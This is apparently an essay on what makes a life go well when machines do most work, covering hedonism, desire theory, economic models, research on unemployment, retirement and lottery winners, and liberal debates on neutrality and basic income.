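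Each version went to only 24 students, so the 13% who chose prison were three people. De Brigard also didn't ask any group Nozick's own question. The Monaco result is also a problem for hedonists, because half of the students turned down a presumably more pleasant life. They may have been thinking of the families they would lose by leaving. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a simple love of reality explains people's answers to Nozick's question, but it isn't evidence that people care only about pleasure.

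Reversing the question also reverses the bias, because people are now used to the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of the students thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's. In his later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributed about 16 points of this roughly 40-point difference to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving Boris a past in both worlds. Habit seems to explain some of the resistance to the machine, but far from all of it.

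Boris would have been much happier in the machine, so even someone who values reality could have sent him there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. A strict hedonist would have said it made no difference, but the survey didn't offer that answer. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it didn't matter. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise a different difficulty, which they call the "freebie problem". Choosing reality in comparisons like this means giving up no happiness, so even a person who is almost sure that only pleasure counts might as well choose it in case she is wrong.

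Part of people's apparent attachment to reality is attachment to particular people. Weijers found in 2018 that 42% of 140 American adults thought they should enter an experience machine. The figure rose to 68% in a second group, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another test, in which 29% accepted the machine but 53% accepted a pill that gives people pleasant experiences and leaves them in the real world. The pill is the better guide to a world of abundance, because people there could feel wonderful without leaving their friends or floating in a tank.

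Weijers concluded that his fairest scenario neither refutes nor supports theories on which only experience matters. Hedonists still have to explain why so many people find the machine unappealing. Roger Crisp, who argued in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) that philosophers should take hedonism more seriously, suggests that hedonists accept that the intuition is strong and explain it by the "paradox of hedonism". People get more pleasure when they aren't aiming at it. A chess player who keeps checking whether she is enjoying herself, for example, cannot lose herself in the game. People who believe that achievement matters in itself will become more absorbed in what they do and enjoy it more, so hedonism can justify holding that belief even if it is false.

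Crisp also uses evolution to cast doubt on the belief, according to *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), a discussion of his work. People may prize accomplishment because groups that praised good hunters ate better, but that wouldn't show that hunting well was good for the hunter. A critic can answer that evolution also shaped our liking for pleasure. Crisp then needs a reason to trust our liking for pleasure more than our regard for accomplishment, perhaps that anyone in pain can feel directly that it is bad.

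On Crisp's account, a hedonist could advise a retired engineer to restore an old locomotive and to care a great deal about getting it right. The advice is sound if he would otherwise mope. But it works less well if he learns that the reason for it is his own pleasure, and he may find it hard to keep caring when a machine could finish the job in a few hours.

### What people want, and how they came to want it

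The experience machine also leads some people to desire theory. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that most people refuse the machine because they want to do things in the actual world, not just seem to do them. For desire theorists, what matters is whether the things people want really happen, not whether people feel satisfied.

Under desire theory, whether a person needs work depends on what she wants. A cashier who wants only the wages from her job loses nothing if she gets the same money without it, but a midwife who has always wanted to deliver babies loses a great deal if mothers prefer machines, even if she has a good pension. Economists like this approach partly because inferring what people want from their choices is easier than measuring how they feel.

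But circumstances shape what people want. The social theorist Jon Elster made this problem well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. Crisp gives the related case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since he was very young. He is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery and chooses to stay, but he has no idea what the other lives would be like. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off as a gardener.

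Some people have learned to want jobs. Suppose a man grew up hearing that a man without a job is worthless. At fifty he loses his job and wants another more than anything. Desire theory counts this as a serious loss, and it is one, but he might gain more from giving up the belief than from finding a new employer. The finding that unemployment hurts Protestants more than others would fit this explanation if their religion causes the difference.

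Other people may learn to want entertainment. A girl might grow up with an endless supply of shows made to her taste and never have to finish anything difficult. At thirty, whenever she wants another series, she gets one. If we judge her life by the number of desires satisfied, it is going very well. Derek Parfit described a more extreme case, a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and always available, so an addict could satisfy that desire every day for decades, but nobody has a reason to start taking it.

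Every desire has a history, including the desire to play the cello, so showing that somebody learned a desire isn't enough to show that they were brainwashed. People may still be tempted to call only one of these two people brainwashed, because someone who admires work will pity the viewer and a critic of work will pity the man looking for a job.

Desire theorists can give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. This resolves the case of Parfit's drug, since hardly anyone wants to be an addict, but not the case of the monk, who wants his whole life to be a monk's. They can instead ask what the monk would want if he knew all the facts. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count blades of grass. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, while others see the case as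 a reason to give up the theory.

To be well informed about life without work, a person probably needs to have tried it, just as Mill's judges must have experienced both of the pleasures they compare. Today nearly everyone who has lived both with and without work grew up expecting to work. If jobs disappeared for good, their grandchildren would know only life without work, so there might never be a generation whose preference could settle the question.

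Anyone who builds a system to give people what they ask for faces this problem. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant for something to watch every evening, and it always finds him something he likes. The assistant satisfies every request, but so does the supplier of Parfit's drug, and the assistant's suggestions have helped to form his next request. Its designers could have it ask what he wants from the coming year. That would help if he regrets how he spends his evenings, but not if he is as content as the monk.

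The designers also couldn't just have the AI sign him up for a choir that he would love if he knew more about it. Crisp points out that on a desire theory, people benefit only from getting what they want, so the man would first have to come to want the choir. The designers would then be deciding which wants he should have, and a rule of only satisfying wants cannot guide that decision.

### How a utilitarian would share out the work

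Economists usually combine these ideas in a "utility function", which ranks a person's possible lives from worse to better. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) uses one to work out who should work and who should get what as machines improve.

They begin with one person, whose utility is *u*(*c* − *c*₀) + *v*(1 − *ℓ*). Here *c* is what she consumes, *c*₀ is what she needs to survive, and *ℓ* is the share of her time that she works, so 1 − *ℓ* is her leisure. Her consumption is *wℓ* + *T*, where *w* is what she could produce by working all the time and *T* is her income from other sources, such as shares or a benefit. Three things can happen to her:

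- She perishes if *w* + *T* is less than *c*₀, because even constant work would not keep her alive.
- She works out of need if she could not survive on *T* alone, or out of choice if she could but her work is productive enough to be worth the lost leisure.
- She stops working if *T* covers her needs and *w* is no higher than *v*′(1)/*u*′(*T* − *c*₀). This is the value of the first bit of leisure she would give up, divided by the value of a little more consumption.

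As *T* rises, extra consumption matters less to her, so she needs a higher wage to make work worthwhile. Automation may lower *w* and raise *T* at the same time. She gains only if the rise in *T* makes up for the fall in *w*. A person who owns no machines and receives no benefit could end up in the group that perishes.

Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing and counts everyone equally. The planner gives everybody the same income and assigns more work to more productive people. As machines improve, the least productive people stop working first, because society loses least when they stop, and eventually everyone does. In the meantime, the most productive people are worst off, because they have the same income as everyone else and less leisure. Real societies are far from this arrangement. Americans near the top consume about four times as much as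 those near the bottom, and by one standard formula a planner would choose that gap only if the wellbeing of people near the top had sixteen times the weight of that of people near the bottom.

The planner can redesign every institution from scratch and knows how productive each person is. People differ in productivity but have the same tastes for consumption and leisure. The most important assumption is that even the first minute of work is a loss to the worker, because leisure is always valuable. This assumption, which is close to Bentham's view of labor, makes it unsurprising that a rich enough society gives up work.

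The result changes once work also brings benefits such as structure, company and meaning. Korinek and Juelfs add a term for these benefits, in which *α* measures how much a given person gets from each hour of work. If *α* is high enough, the planner never takes that person's work away, even if she produces nothing. Korinek and Juelfs think *α* is low for many people, citing a Gallup report that about 65% of American employees are not engaged at work. They infer that such people would give up their jobs for a payment smaller than their wage. That is a big step, since someone can be bored by a job and still dread having nowhere to go without it.

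In this version of the model, *α* stays the same however little the person produces. That may be right for an office worker who mainly enjoys being with colleagues, but it is doubtful for a hospice nurse, whose *α* could fall with her productivity once patients no longer needed her. If it did fall, the model would overstate how much work is worth keeping for its own sake.

Korinek and Juelfs also allow for people misjudging what work does for them, an economic version of the problem of adaptive preferences. In one example, a man tells himself that work is essential to his happiness, though he would be happier spending more time with his family. In another, a man spends his days in loneliness and would be happier with a regular job. The planner would tax the first man's work and subsidize the second's, by an amount that depends on the gap between the true benefit of work and the benefit each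 man perceives. The planner would also subsidize work that benefits others, for example by keeping society stable.

Setting the right tax requires knowing the true benefit, which we can't infer from the men's choices because those choices rest on the mistake. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that a society may find it hard to agree on such benefits. They conjecture that in the long run it would do better to find other sources of structure and company than to keep people in jobs to provide them. Some people without jobs already have to find structure and company elsewhere, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether it can be done.

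## How well do people live without paid work?

Many people already live without a job. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, an AI company, brought together studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They wanted to know what these groups could teach a society that automates most of its work. Most retirees are content without a job, although 67% of respondents in a recent American poll cited in the paper said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The unemployed, however, are much less satisfied with their lives than people who have a job.

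Researchers mostly measure either affective wellbeing, which is how people feel from moment to moment, or evaluative wellbeing, which is how they judge their lives overall. The choice matters because unemployment affects the two differently.

### What losing a job does

Economists count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job and could start one, so unemployed people by definition want a job they don't have. Studies that follow the same people for years find that life satisfaction and mental health fall after a job loss by more than the lost income can explain, and get worse the longer the person is out of work. Some of the harm may outlast the unemployment. German researchers found lower wellbeing five years after people had gone back to work, but an American researcher using the same methods found no lasting effect.

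A man may lose his job because he drinks, so comparing people with and without jobs can mislead. When a whole plant closes, workers lose their jobs whether or not they drink. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, used Danish records to follow 33,070 men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. They compared these men with a much larger group in stable workplaces, weighted to match them in age, education, pay, earlier illnesses and many other characteristics.

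In the year of the closure, about 0.36% of the displaced men died, compared with 0.20% of the others, an 84% higher risk. Over twenty years, about 11.7% of the displaced men and 10.6% of the others died, a 10% higher risk. Chan and colleagues quote increases of 79% and 11%, from the version that the two economists published in 2012.

In absolute terms, this comes to about 17 extra deaths per 10,000 men in the first year and 110 per 10,000 over twenty years. Because the gap kept growing, job loss did more than hasten deaths that were about to happen anyway. Heart disease, strokes and other circulatory diseases made up about three fifths of the extra deaths in the first year. Suicide was about four times as common as in the comparison group, though that figure is based on only 15 deaths. Browning and Heinesen found no clear effect on cancer deaths, which they had not expected job loss to cause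 quickly.

Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty alone is unlikely to explain these deaths. But the men had all been steady full-time workers, and the figures include those who soon found another job. The figures therefore measure the harm of suddenly losing a job rather than the harm of living without one.

### Marienthal and the hidden benefits of a job

The best-known explanation of why unemployment hurts comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied the village with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, and they published their findings in 1933. About three quarters of the families had nobody in work. The villagers had far more time to read, but loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The researchers also timed people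 walking down the main street. The men dawdled and kept stopping, while the women, who still had households to run, hurried.

Jahoda later argued that a job has a "manifest" benefit, pay, and five "latent" benefits that people get without seeking them: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and collective purpose. A job imposes these on people, whereas free time does not. A weaver who has to be at her loom at seven doesn't need to decide each morning whether to get up, and she sees her workmates whether or not she feels sociable.

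The psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that Jahoda had underrated money. In his view, people want to plan and direct their own lives, and the unemployed suffer mainly because poverty and insecurity prevent them from doing so. Conditions in Marienthal give his view some support. Families lived on a fraction of their old wages, and when a dog or cat disappeared, its owner assumed that somebody had eaten it. Someone that poor might stop reading novels because he is worried about food, and a timetable wouldn't help him much.

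The disagreement matters for automation because a secure income would prevent most of the harm if Fryer is right, but would leave much of it in place if Jahoda is. Creed and Macintyre tested both explanations on unemployed Australians in 2001. Financial strain was the best predictor of low wellbeing, but status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't rule out that misery makes life feel purposeless, rather than the other way round.

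Other research suggests that money matters a lot. In American states with more generous unemployment benefits, losing a job has less effect on suicide and on how healthy people feel. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, though Europeans also differ in their attitudes to work.

Social contact is the most doubtful item on Jahoda's list. Hoang and Knabe (2022), in *Social Contacts, Unemployment, and Experienced Well-Being*, used British diaries in which people recorded what they did, who they were with and how much they enjoyed it. The unemployed spent over two more waking hours a day alone than the employed. But people enjoyed being with colleagues only a little and being with family and friends a lot, so a little extra time with family and friends made up for the loss. The sample included only 124 unemployed people. Ratings of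 enjoyment on the day may also miss some of the value of having colleagues, since a person can find them tiresome and still be glad that they would notice if she didn't turn up.

### Good days in a disappointing life

Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person reconstructed the previous day, activity by activity, and rated how strongly they had felt various emotions during each. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives. They also felt worse than employed people when doing the same things, which the researchers call the "saddening effect". But over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good.

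A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an employed woman works for eight hours, feeling 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and spends her other eight waking hours at leisure, feeling 7. Her average for the day is 5. Her unemployed brother has sixteen hours of leisure, but worry and shame reduce his enjoyment of it from 7 to 5, so his average is also 5. He feels worse than his sister during leisure, but he spends no time at work, which most people rank among the least pleasant parts of the day. This second influence is called the time-composition effect.

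In the German interviews, employed people felt better than unemployed people on Sundays, but the difference nearly vanished on weekdays. For example, an employed woman's mood might be at 7 on a Sunday, when she isn't working, while an unemployed man's stays at 5.

Later studies in Germany, France and Britain also found that the two effects roughly cancel out. American results are less clear. Krueger and Mueller found that unemployed Americans felt more sadness and pain over the day, while another team found no difference in overall mood. FORRT's *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one attempt to replicate Krueger and Mueller's work. The results were mixed because they depended on who counted as unemployed and which measure the researchers chose.

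A hedonist who looks only at these averages would conclude that the brother is doing about as well as his sister, while someone who thinks wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life would say that he is doing much worse. More diary studies would not settle the disagreement, because the two could accept all the same data and still differ about what wellbeing is.

The hedonist still has reason to worry about unemployment, because people who die early lose all the pleasure they would have had. The saddening effect is also a loss by the hedonist's standard. Without it, the brother would average 7 and be considerably better off than his sister. Krueger and Mueller suggested several possible causes, including having less money to spend on leisure, having more time to think about one's troubles, and enjoying leisure less the more of it one has. Machines that produce great wealth could remove the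 lack of money, but they might make the excess of leisure worse.

Life-satisfaction theorists face a different problem because a low score may partly reflect what people have learned to expect of themselves. People judge their lives against an idea of how a life should go, and Knabe and colleagues suggest that for the unemployed, this idea still includes a job. An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes people who mostly enjoy their days but suffer when someone asks them to reflect on their lives.

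### People who could afford to stop

Lottery winners can leave work without falling into poverty. In several American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize in a Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would hardly support a young family for life, but in one of the American studies it was $7.2 million, and even the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Older winners were more likely to retire, and people whose work was central to their identity were less likely to. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or shorten their hours.

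These figures show what people choose, which is much stronger evidence about well-being for a desire theorist than for a hedonist. Winners also choose in a society where their friends are busy on weekdays and strangers first ask what they do, so a woman might keep her job at the bank partly because nobody is free for lunch.

In a survey, people are readier to leave. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports on 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where he works, supported the survey. He sorted workers into four profiles by what mainly motivates them:

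| Profile | What the worker mainly values | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning or contributing to society | One third |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging and company | 23% |
| Status-driven | Recognition and prestige | 17% |

The profiles are spread fairly evenly across occupations and income levels, which suggests that people outside the professions also care about more than the wage. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) also describes how the amount of meaning people get from their work varies greatly, both among today's workers and over time.

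Jacobs then asked how large a guaranteed income people would want in exchange for leaving their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%). Among intrinsically motivated workers, who say they value their work for its own sake, nearly one in four would refuse 120%, but the typical worker would leave for 80%. The typical transactional worker would leave for 70%.

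This seems to conflict with how lottery winners behave, partly, perhaps, because Jacobs asked about leaving a particular job. A winner who quits a warehouse job to open a bakery has left that job but is still working. People may also be bad at predicting what they would do. Either way, a society that paid everyone to leave their job would satisfy most workers' stated wishes, but a large minority would feel they had lost something.

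In a large American trial, researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the larger payments reduced the share of recipients in the labor market by two percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and recipients didn't find better jobs.

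Sarah Miller and colleagues studied the same people's health in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024). At first, recipients felt less stress and had more secure access to food, but these gains faded. By the second year their mental health was no better than the comparison group's, and their physical health didn't improve. These results count against the view that money alone makes people flourish, but they are weak evidence about life after work, because $1,000 a month isn't enough to live on, everyone knew the payments would end, and most recipients kept their jobs.

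### Leaving by choice

Retirement is the most encouraging case. In large American surveys, over 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. A study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% changed little, 25% dipped and then recovered, and 5% steadily improved, often after leaving an unpleasant job. It found no group that declined permanently, though it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

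The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced to retire, for example by an employer, an illness or a sick parent, report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees. The difference remains when researchers take health and income into account, which matters because illness can both end a career and make a person miserable.

A study of mothers found something similar. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, behind even those who had to work for the money and would rather have been at home. Chan and colleagues conclude that choice matters more than whether a person works. That is plausible, but "choice" here partly means getting what one wants, and it isn't surprising that people who get what they want are happier.

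Retirement has drawbacks even when people welcome it. Economists comparing countries with different pension ages have found that early retirement lowers scores on memory and other mental tests. Retirees also tend to lose a little of their sense of purpose, although those who leave hard jobs with little autonomy often gain some.

Other activities can replace some of what people got from a job. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and the benefits appear at one or two hours a week. Healthy, cheerful people are also more likely to volunteer, so the true effect is probably smaller than it looks. Grandparents who occasionally look after their grandchildren tend to have better mental health, but those who are the main carers often find it a strain. If a few hours a week are enough, people could replace the latent benefits of work in far less time than a forty-hour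 job takes.

### Living on someone else's money

A retiree usually has a pension that nobody can easily take away, but a dependent spouse doesn't, and neither would a population that lived on payments from a government or from the owners of the machines.

Research on marriage finds that women with their own income are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. When couples divorce after fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women gave up years of earnings to raise children. A wife may be content for thirty years and still be in a weak position if the marriage ends, which a survey measuring only her satisfaction would not show.

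Gulf citizens have long depended on the state, mostly through government jobs. In 2001, governments employed over 60% of working citizens in most Gulf countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. Across Arab countries, public employees report more happiness and life satisfaction than private-sector employees, and many young people stay unemployed while they wait for such attractive jobs. Public jobs usually offer better pay, more security and lighter work. The comparison is therefore evidence that people like comfortable jobs, but we can't tell from it whether they would have been just as happy with the salary alone.

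After oil prices fell sharply in 2014, some Gulf governments cut subsidies. When citizens protested, the authorities often restricted their freedom to organize. Wage earners can at least threaten to stop working, but a government that doesn't need its citizens' labor has less reason to listen to them.

Public jobs can do lasting good. During the Depression, the American government's Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men to plant trees and build parks. Taking part added about a year to their lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. They started out poor and often hungry, so food, training and wages may explain these gains better than a sense of purpose does.

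### Scholars, courtiers and ladies on committees

Some groups have lived without paid work for generations and never regarded it as a misfortune. In Israel, many ultra-Orthodox men study the Torah full time. Eli Berman's *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000) reported that about 60% of ultra-Orthodox men of prime working age were in religious schools instead of jobs. Their families live on state support, donations and, often, the wives' wages.

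These men have most of what Jahoda thought a job provides: fixed hours, study partners, an honored position and a purpose, since they believe their study sustains the world. Berman argued that studying also proves a man's commitment to a community whose members help each other generously. A man who took a job would gain a wage but could lose standing, the reverse of the usual stigma against not working.

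In Israeli government surveys, ultra-Orthodox Jews report higher life satisfaction than other Jewish Israelis, although they are much poorer. But the surveys include women, many of whom have jobs, and faith and large families could explain the result even if study contributes nothing. The surveys also don't show how a man feels if he has no talent for study and nothing else respectable to do. The men who study instead of working also depend on outsiders. In 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting them from military service, a decision that put part of their funding at risk.

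Aristocrats had more money and less study to do. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, looks at the court of Louis XIV through the memoirs of the duke of Saint-Simon, who spent much of his life on disputes about precedence, such as which hats magistrates could wear in front of dukes. Courtiers lived in comfort and had the best playwrights in Europe, but they used both mainly as a setting for intrigue, and went to the theater to see who else was there.

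Collier's closest modern parallel comes from a 1984 sociological study of upper-class women in a Midwestern American city. Only one of them had a job. They raised money and sat on the boards of operas and hospitals. Most enjoyed this, but about a third disliked it and did it anyway. One said the satisfaction came from the "illusion of being useful". The women come across as fairly content, although Keynes had thought he saw a nervous breakdown among women like them. Collier calls this a good but small life, spent among the same few families and clubs.

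The third group, the working-class Italian Americans of Boston's West End in the 1950s, did have jobs. They earned what they needed, took no pride in their work, and spent their evenings talking with relatives and childhood friends. Their life was warm but strict. For example, boys might bully another boy for doing well at school.

Collier concludes that people can do without work but not without the respect of others. A job lets them earn respect from strangers for what they do. Where that isn't possible, respect depends on belonging to a group, whose members then police one another. This is a serious worry about a future built on relationships, and it adds to Jahoda's account, in which status is only one of five benefits. But three groups are a small sample, and Collier picked them. Courtiers also lived under a king who could make or ruin them, and many of their quarrels were about rank.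 People who write memoirs are also more likely to record grudges than ordinary pleasant afternoons.

### If nearly everyone stopped

The evidence that stigma matters is strong. German researchers followed unemployed people as they reached retirement age and found that their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age. The main change was that they could now call themselves retired.

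Stigma also depends on whether other people are working. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, the other adults in the household or many people of the same sex in the region are unemployed too. Unemployment hurts more in countries where people believe strongly in a duty to work, and it usually hurts men more than women. These findings, like the earlier one about Protestants, suggest that the shame would fade if nearly everyone stopped working.

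Job loss also harms people in ways that don't depend on shame. Browning and Heinesen found that it raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. A man whose neighbors are also jobless may feel less of a failure, but he has a harder time finding another job. In Marienthal, most families were out of work together, and people still lost their sense of time and their interest in books. They were also very poor and lived in a country where other people had jobs, so we can't tell from the village what would happen under abundance. But it is evidence against the idea that unemployment stops making people miserable once everyone around them is unemployed too.

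In a society divided between people with jobs and people without, today's unemployed are a fairly direct guide to how those without would live. They tend to fare badly, especially where benefits are low. If work became optional, lottery winners and voluntary retirees would be better guides. Their experience suggests that many people would keep working, at least at first, and that most who stopped would be all right.

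The evidence is thinnest for a world where nobody can get a job. Like forced retirees, people there would not have chosen to stop working, but forced retirees can see colleagues who stayed on and can imagine having stayed with them. It is unclear how much people would miss a choice that nobody has. Retirees also differ because they often see their leisure as earned over forty years of work, and a twenty-year-old who has never had a job can't see it that way.

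Torah students and courtiers come closer in this respect, because they learned from childhood how to spend their time and what others would respect them for, while the Danish men had learned to be workers. If upbringing matters this much, the first generation without jobs would probably have the hardest time, and their grandchildren's happiness would depend on what had replaced careers as a way to earn respect.

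## Can a society be neutral between work and leisure?

If careers disappear, people will need other ways to fill their time and earn respect, and governments may want to choose those ways for them. Many liberal philosophers would object, because they hold that the state should not favor one reasonable view of the good life over another, a principle known as liberal neutrality. Korinek and Juelfs's planner taxes a man's work because it believes he would be happier with his family. This violates neutrality even if he would be happier.

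### Why liberals want a neutral state

In his essay "Liberalism" (1978), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin stated the principle that political decisions should be as independent as possible of any particular view of what gives value to life. His examples included a scholar who values contemplation and a man who likes to drink beer in front of the television. Dworkin thought the state should treat the two as equals, whereas Aristotle would have wanted it to educate the second man.

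The liberal philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known reason for neutrality. He argued that people who live under free institutions will always disagree about religion and the good life, even if none of them is selfish or stupid. The evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their life experience affects their judgment. A woman whose father started drinking after he lost his job may value work more than a woman whose father was always at the office. Rawls thought that only an oppressive state could make everyone agree, as the Inquisition tried to do in the Middle Ages. Since political power belongs to all citizens equally, he wanted them to settle the basic terms of their society on grounds that all could reasonably accept.

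A person can accept this argument and still be certain that an idle life is bad, as long as she agrees that her certainty is not a good enough reason for a law. Rawls also limited the principle to the constitution and basic questions of justice. Once a society has dealt with those, he allowed voters to protect a wilderness for its beauty or pay for grand projects in art and science.

Charles Larmore bases neutrality on respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he argues that people can think and act on reasons, so anyone who wants to coerce them should offer a justification they could also accept. Critics answer that a state can respect a person's ability to reason while rejecting her opinions, for example by telling her honestly why it thinks work is good for people. Martha Nussbaum replies that when a government belittles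 people's deepest beliefs, it treats them as lesser citizens. Her reply applies more clearly to a family that has lived for Torah study for generations than to a man who likes to sleep late.

### Aim, justification and effect

Laws about Sunday rest illustrate several meanings of neutrality. In 1961 the United States Supreme Court upheld state laws that closed most shops on Sundays.

A law is neutral in aim if the government isn't trying to favor any way of life. Early Sunday laws failed this test because legislators wanted people to go to church. A Sunday law meant only to give shop workers a day off would be neutral in aim.

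A law is neutral in justification if the government can defend it without claiming that some ways of life are better than others. The Court accepted such a defense, that everyone benefits from a common day of rest whatever they believe. A law can be neutral in this sense and still aim to favor one way of life. For example, a state might promote one religion purely to keep the peace. Its reason would be neutral, but it would still be trying to win converts.

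A law is neutral in effect if it makes no way of life harder to follow or less popular. Sunday closing laws were far from neutral by this standard. Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia, who already closed on Saturdays for the Sabbath, lost a second day's trade. They sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them.

Few liberals defend neutrality of effect, because hardly any law could achieve it. Even free speech favors persuasive religions over dull ones. To cancel out such effects, a government would have to track every group's membership and support those losing members, which would be unfair to everyone else. Rawls considered this impracticable, and he agreed with the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin that no society has room for every valuable way of life. One exception is Tahzib (2019), whose *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* treats consequences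 as one part of neutrality.

### The surfer off Malibu

The best-known test case is a surfer who could work but prefers not to. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. He measured how well off people are by their "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people need whatever their plans. In 1974, the economist Richard Musgrave pointed out that if leisure is left out of this measure, a man who gives up a good salary to surf counts as one of the worst-off, and people with jobs owe him support.

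In *The priority of right and ideas of the good* (1988), Rawls argued that people who "surf all day off Malibu" must support themselves, and he suggested counting leisure as a primary good. If the standard working day is eight hours and the poorest full-time worker earns $25,000 a year, Rawls would count the surfer's eight extra hours of daily leisure as equivalent to that $25,000. The surfer would then be no worse off than the worker and would have no claim on him.

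Rawls added that society must make sure worthwhile work is available. Otherwise his method would treat a woman who can't find a job as if she had chosen leisure. The method also gives strange results when machines do most of the work. If the standard working day fell to ten minutes and the poorest worker still received $25,000, the surfer's ten extra minutes of leisure would also count as $25,000, although almost none of the worker's income would come from his ten minutes of work.

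The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs sided with the surfer. The title of his *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) is a reply to Rawls, though Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) also traces it to Hawaii in the early 1970s, where people feared that hippies would flock to the islands to live on welfare. Van Parijs argued that justice requires giving everyone the greatest possible means to live as they might want to. He thought Rawls's method favored people who want money over people who want time.

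Van Parijs imagined two people: Crazy, who wants a high income, and Lazy, who wants free time. Nobody made the land they live on, so each has an equal claim to it. If Lazy doesn't want to farm his half, Crazy can farm it but owes him rent. If the rent is $4,000 a year, Lazy can live modestly on it, and Crazy keeps the rest of what he earns.

Land and inherited wealth would pay for only a small basic income, so Van Parijs treated scarce jobs as a shared resource too. Suppose a man earns $40,000 in a job that an equally capable unemployed woman would gladly do for $30,000. The extra $10,000 resembles rent on land, because he receives it only for holding something others want. The state could tax it and share out the proceeds.

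The reciprocity objection is that people who accept the benefits of others' work should contribute something in return. White (1997), in *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income*, argues that the appeal to shared assets doesn't answer this objection when the basic income is substantial. Lazy's food still depends partly on Crazy's ploughing. Allègre, in *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?*, adds that an equal share of resources gives people a right to use them but not a right to what others produce with them. On this view, Lazy may plant his half or leave it wild, but he has no right to Crazy's crops.

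White's principle also applies to the rich. The Citizen's Income Trust's review of his book *The Civic Minimum* (2003) explains that everyone who benefits from society has a duty to contribute, so an heir who lives on dividends owes as much as the surfer. Unpaid care counts as a contribution, and the duty applies only once society is reasonably fair. White later became more sympathetic to basic income. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, he judged that three replies to the objection are powerful together. One appeals to inherited assets, which people today did nothing to create.

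### If the surfer is no burden to anyone

*Who Exploits Who* (2024) discusses a definition on which one person exploits another if the first would be worse off without the second, and the second would be better off without the first. Suppose Ann catches ten fish a day by hand and the state gives two of them to a surfer. He would be worse off without her and she would be better off without him, so he exploits her by this definition.

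Now suppose Ann owns a machine that catches the fish while she sleeps. If the state still takes two fish for the surfer, she is worse off, but she loses no effort. Her complaint therefore depends on whether all the fish were hers. If the machine was built with knowledge that belongs to everyone, or fishes in a common sea, two of the fish may already have belonged to the surfer. The argument is now about who owns the machines, and Van Parijs's appeal to shared assets becomes much stronger because nobody has to work to make those assets productive. If the machine catches more fish than anyone can eat, Ann has no complaint.

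*Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income* (Lister, 2020) offers another account of reciprocity, as a limit on what people owe each other as well as a duty. On this view, people don't have to share with someone who refuses to do his part, but if society has no part for him to do, he hasn't refused anything.

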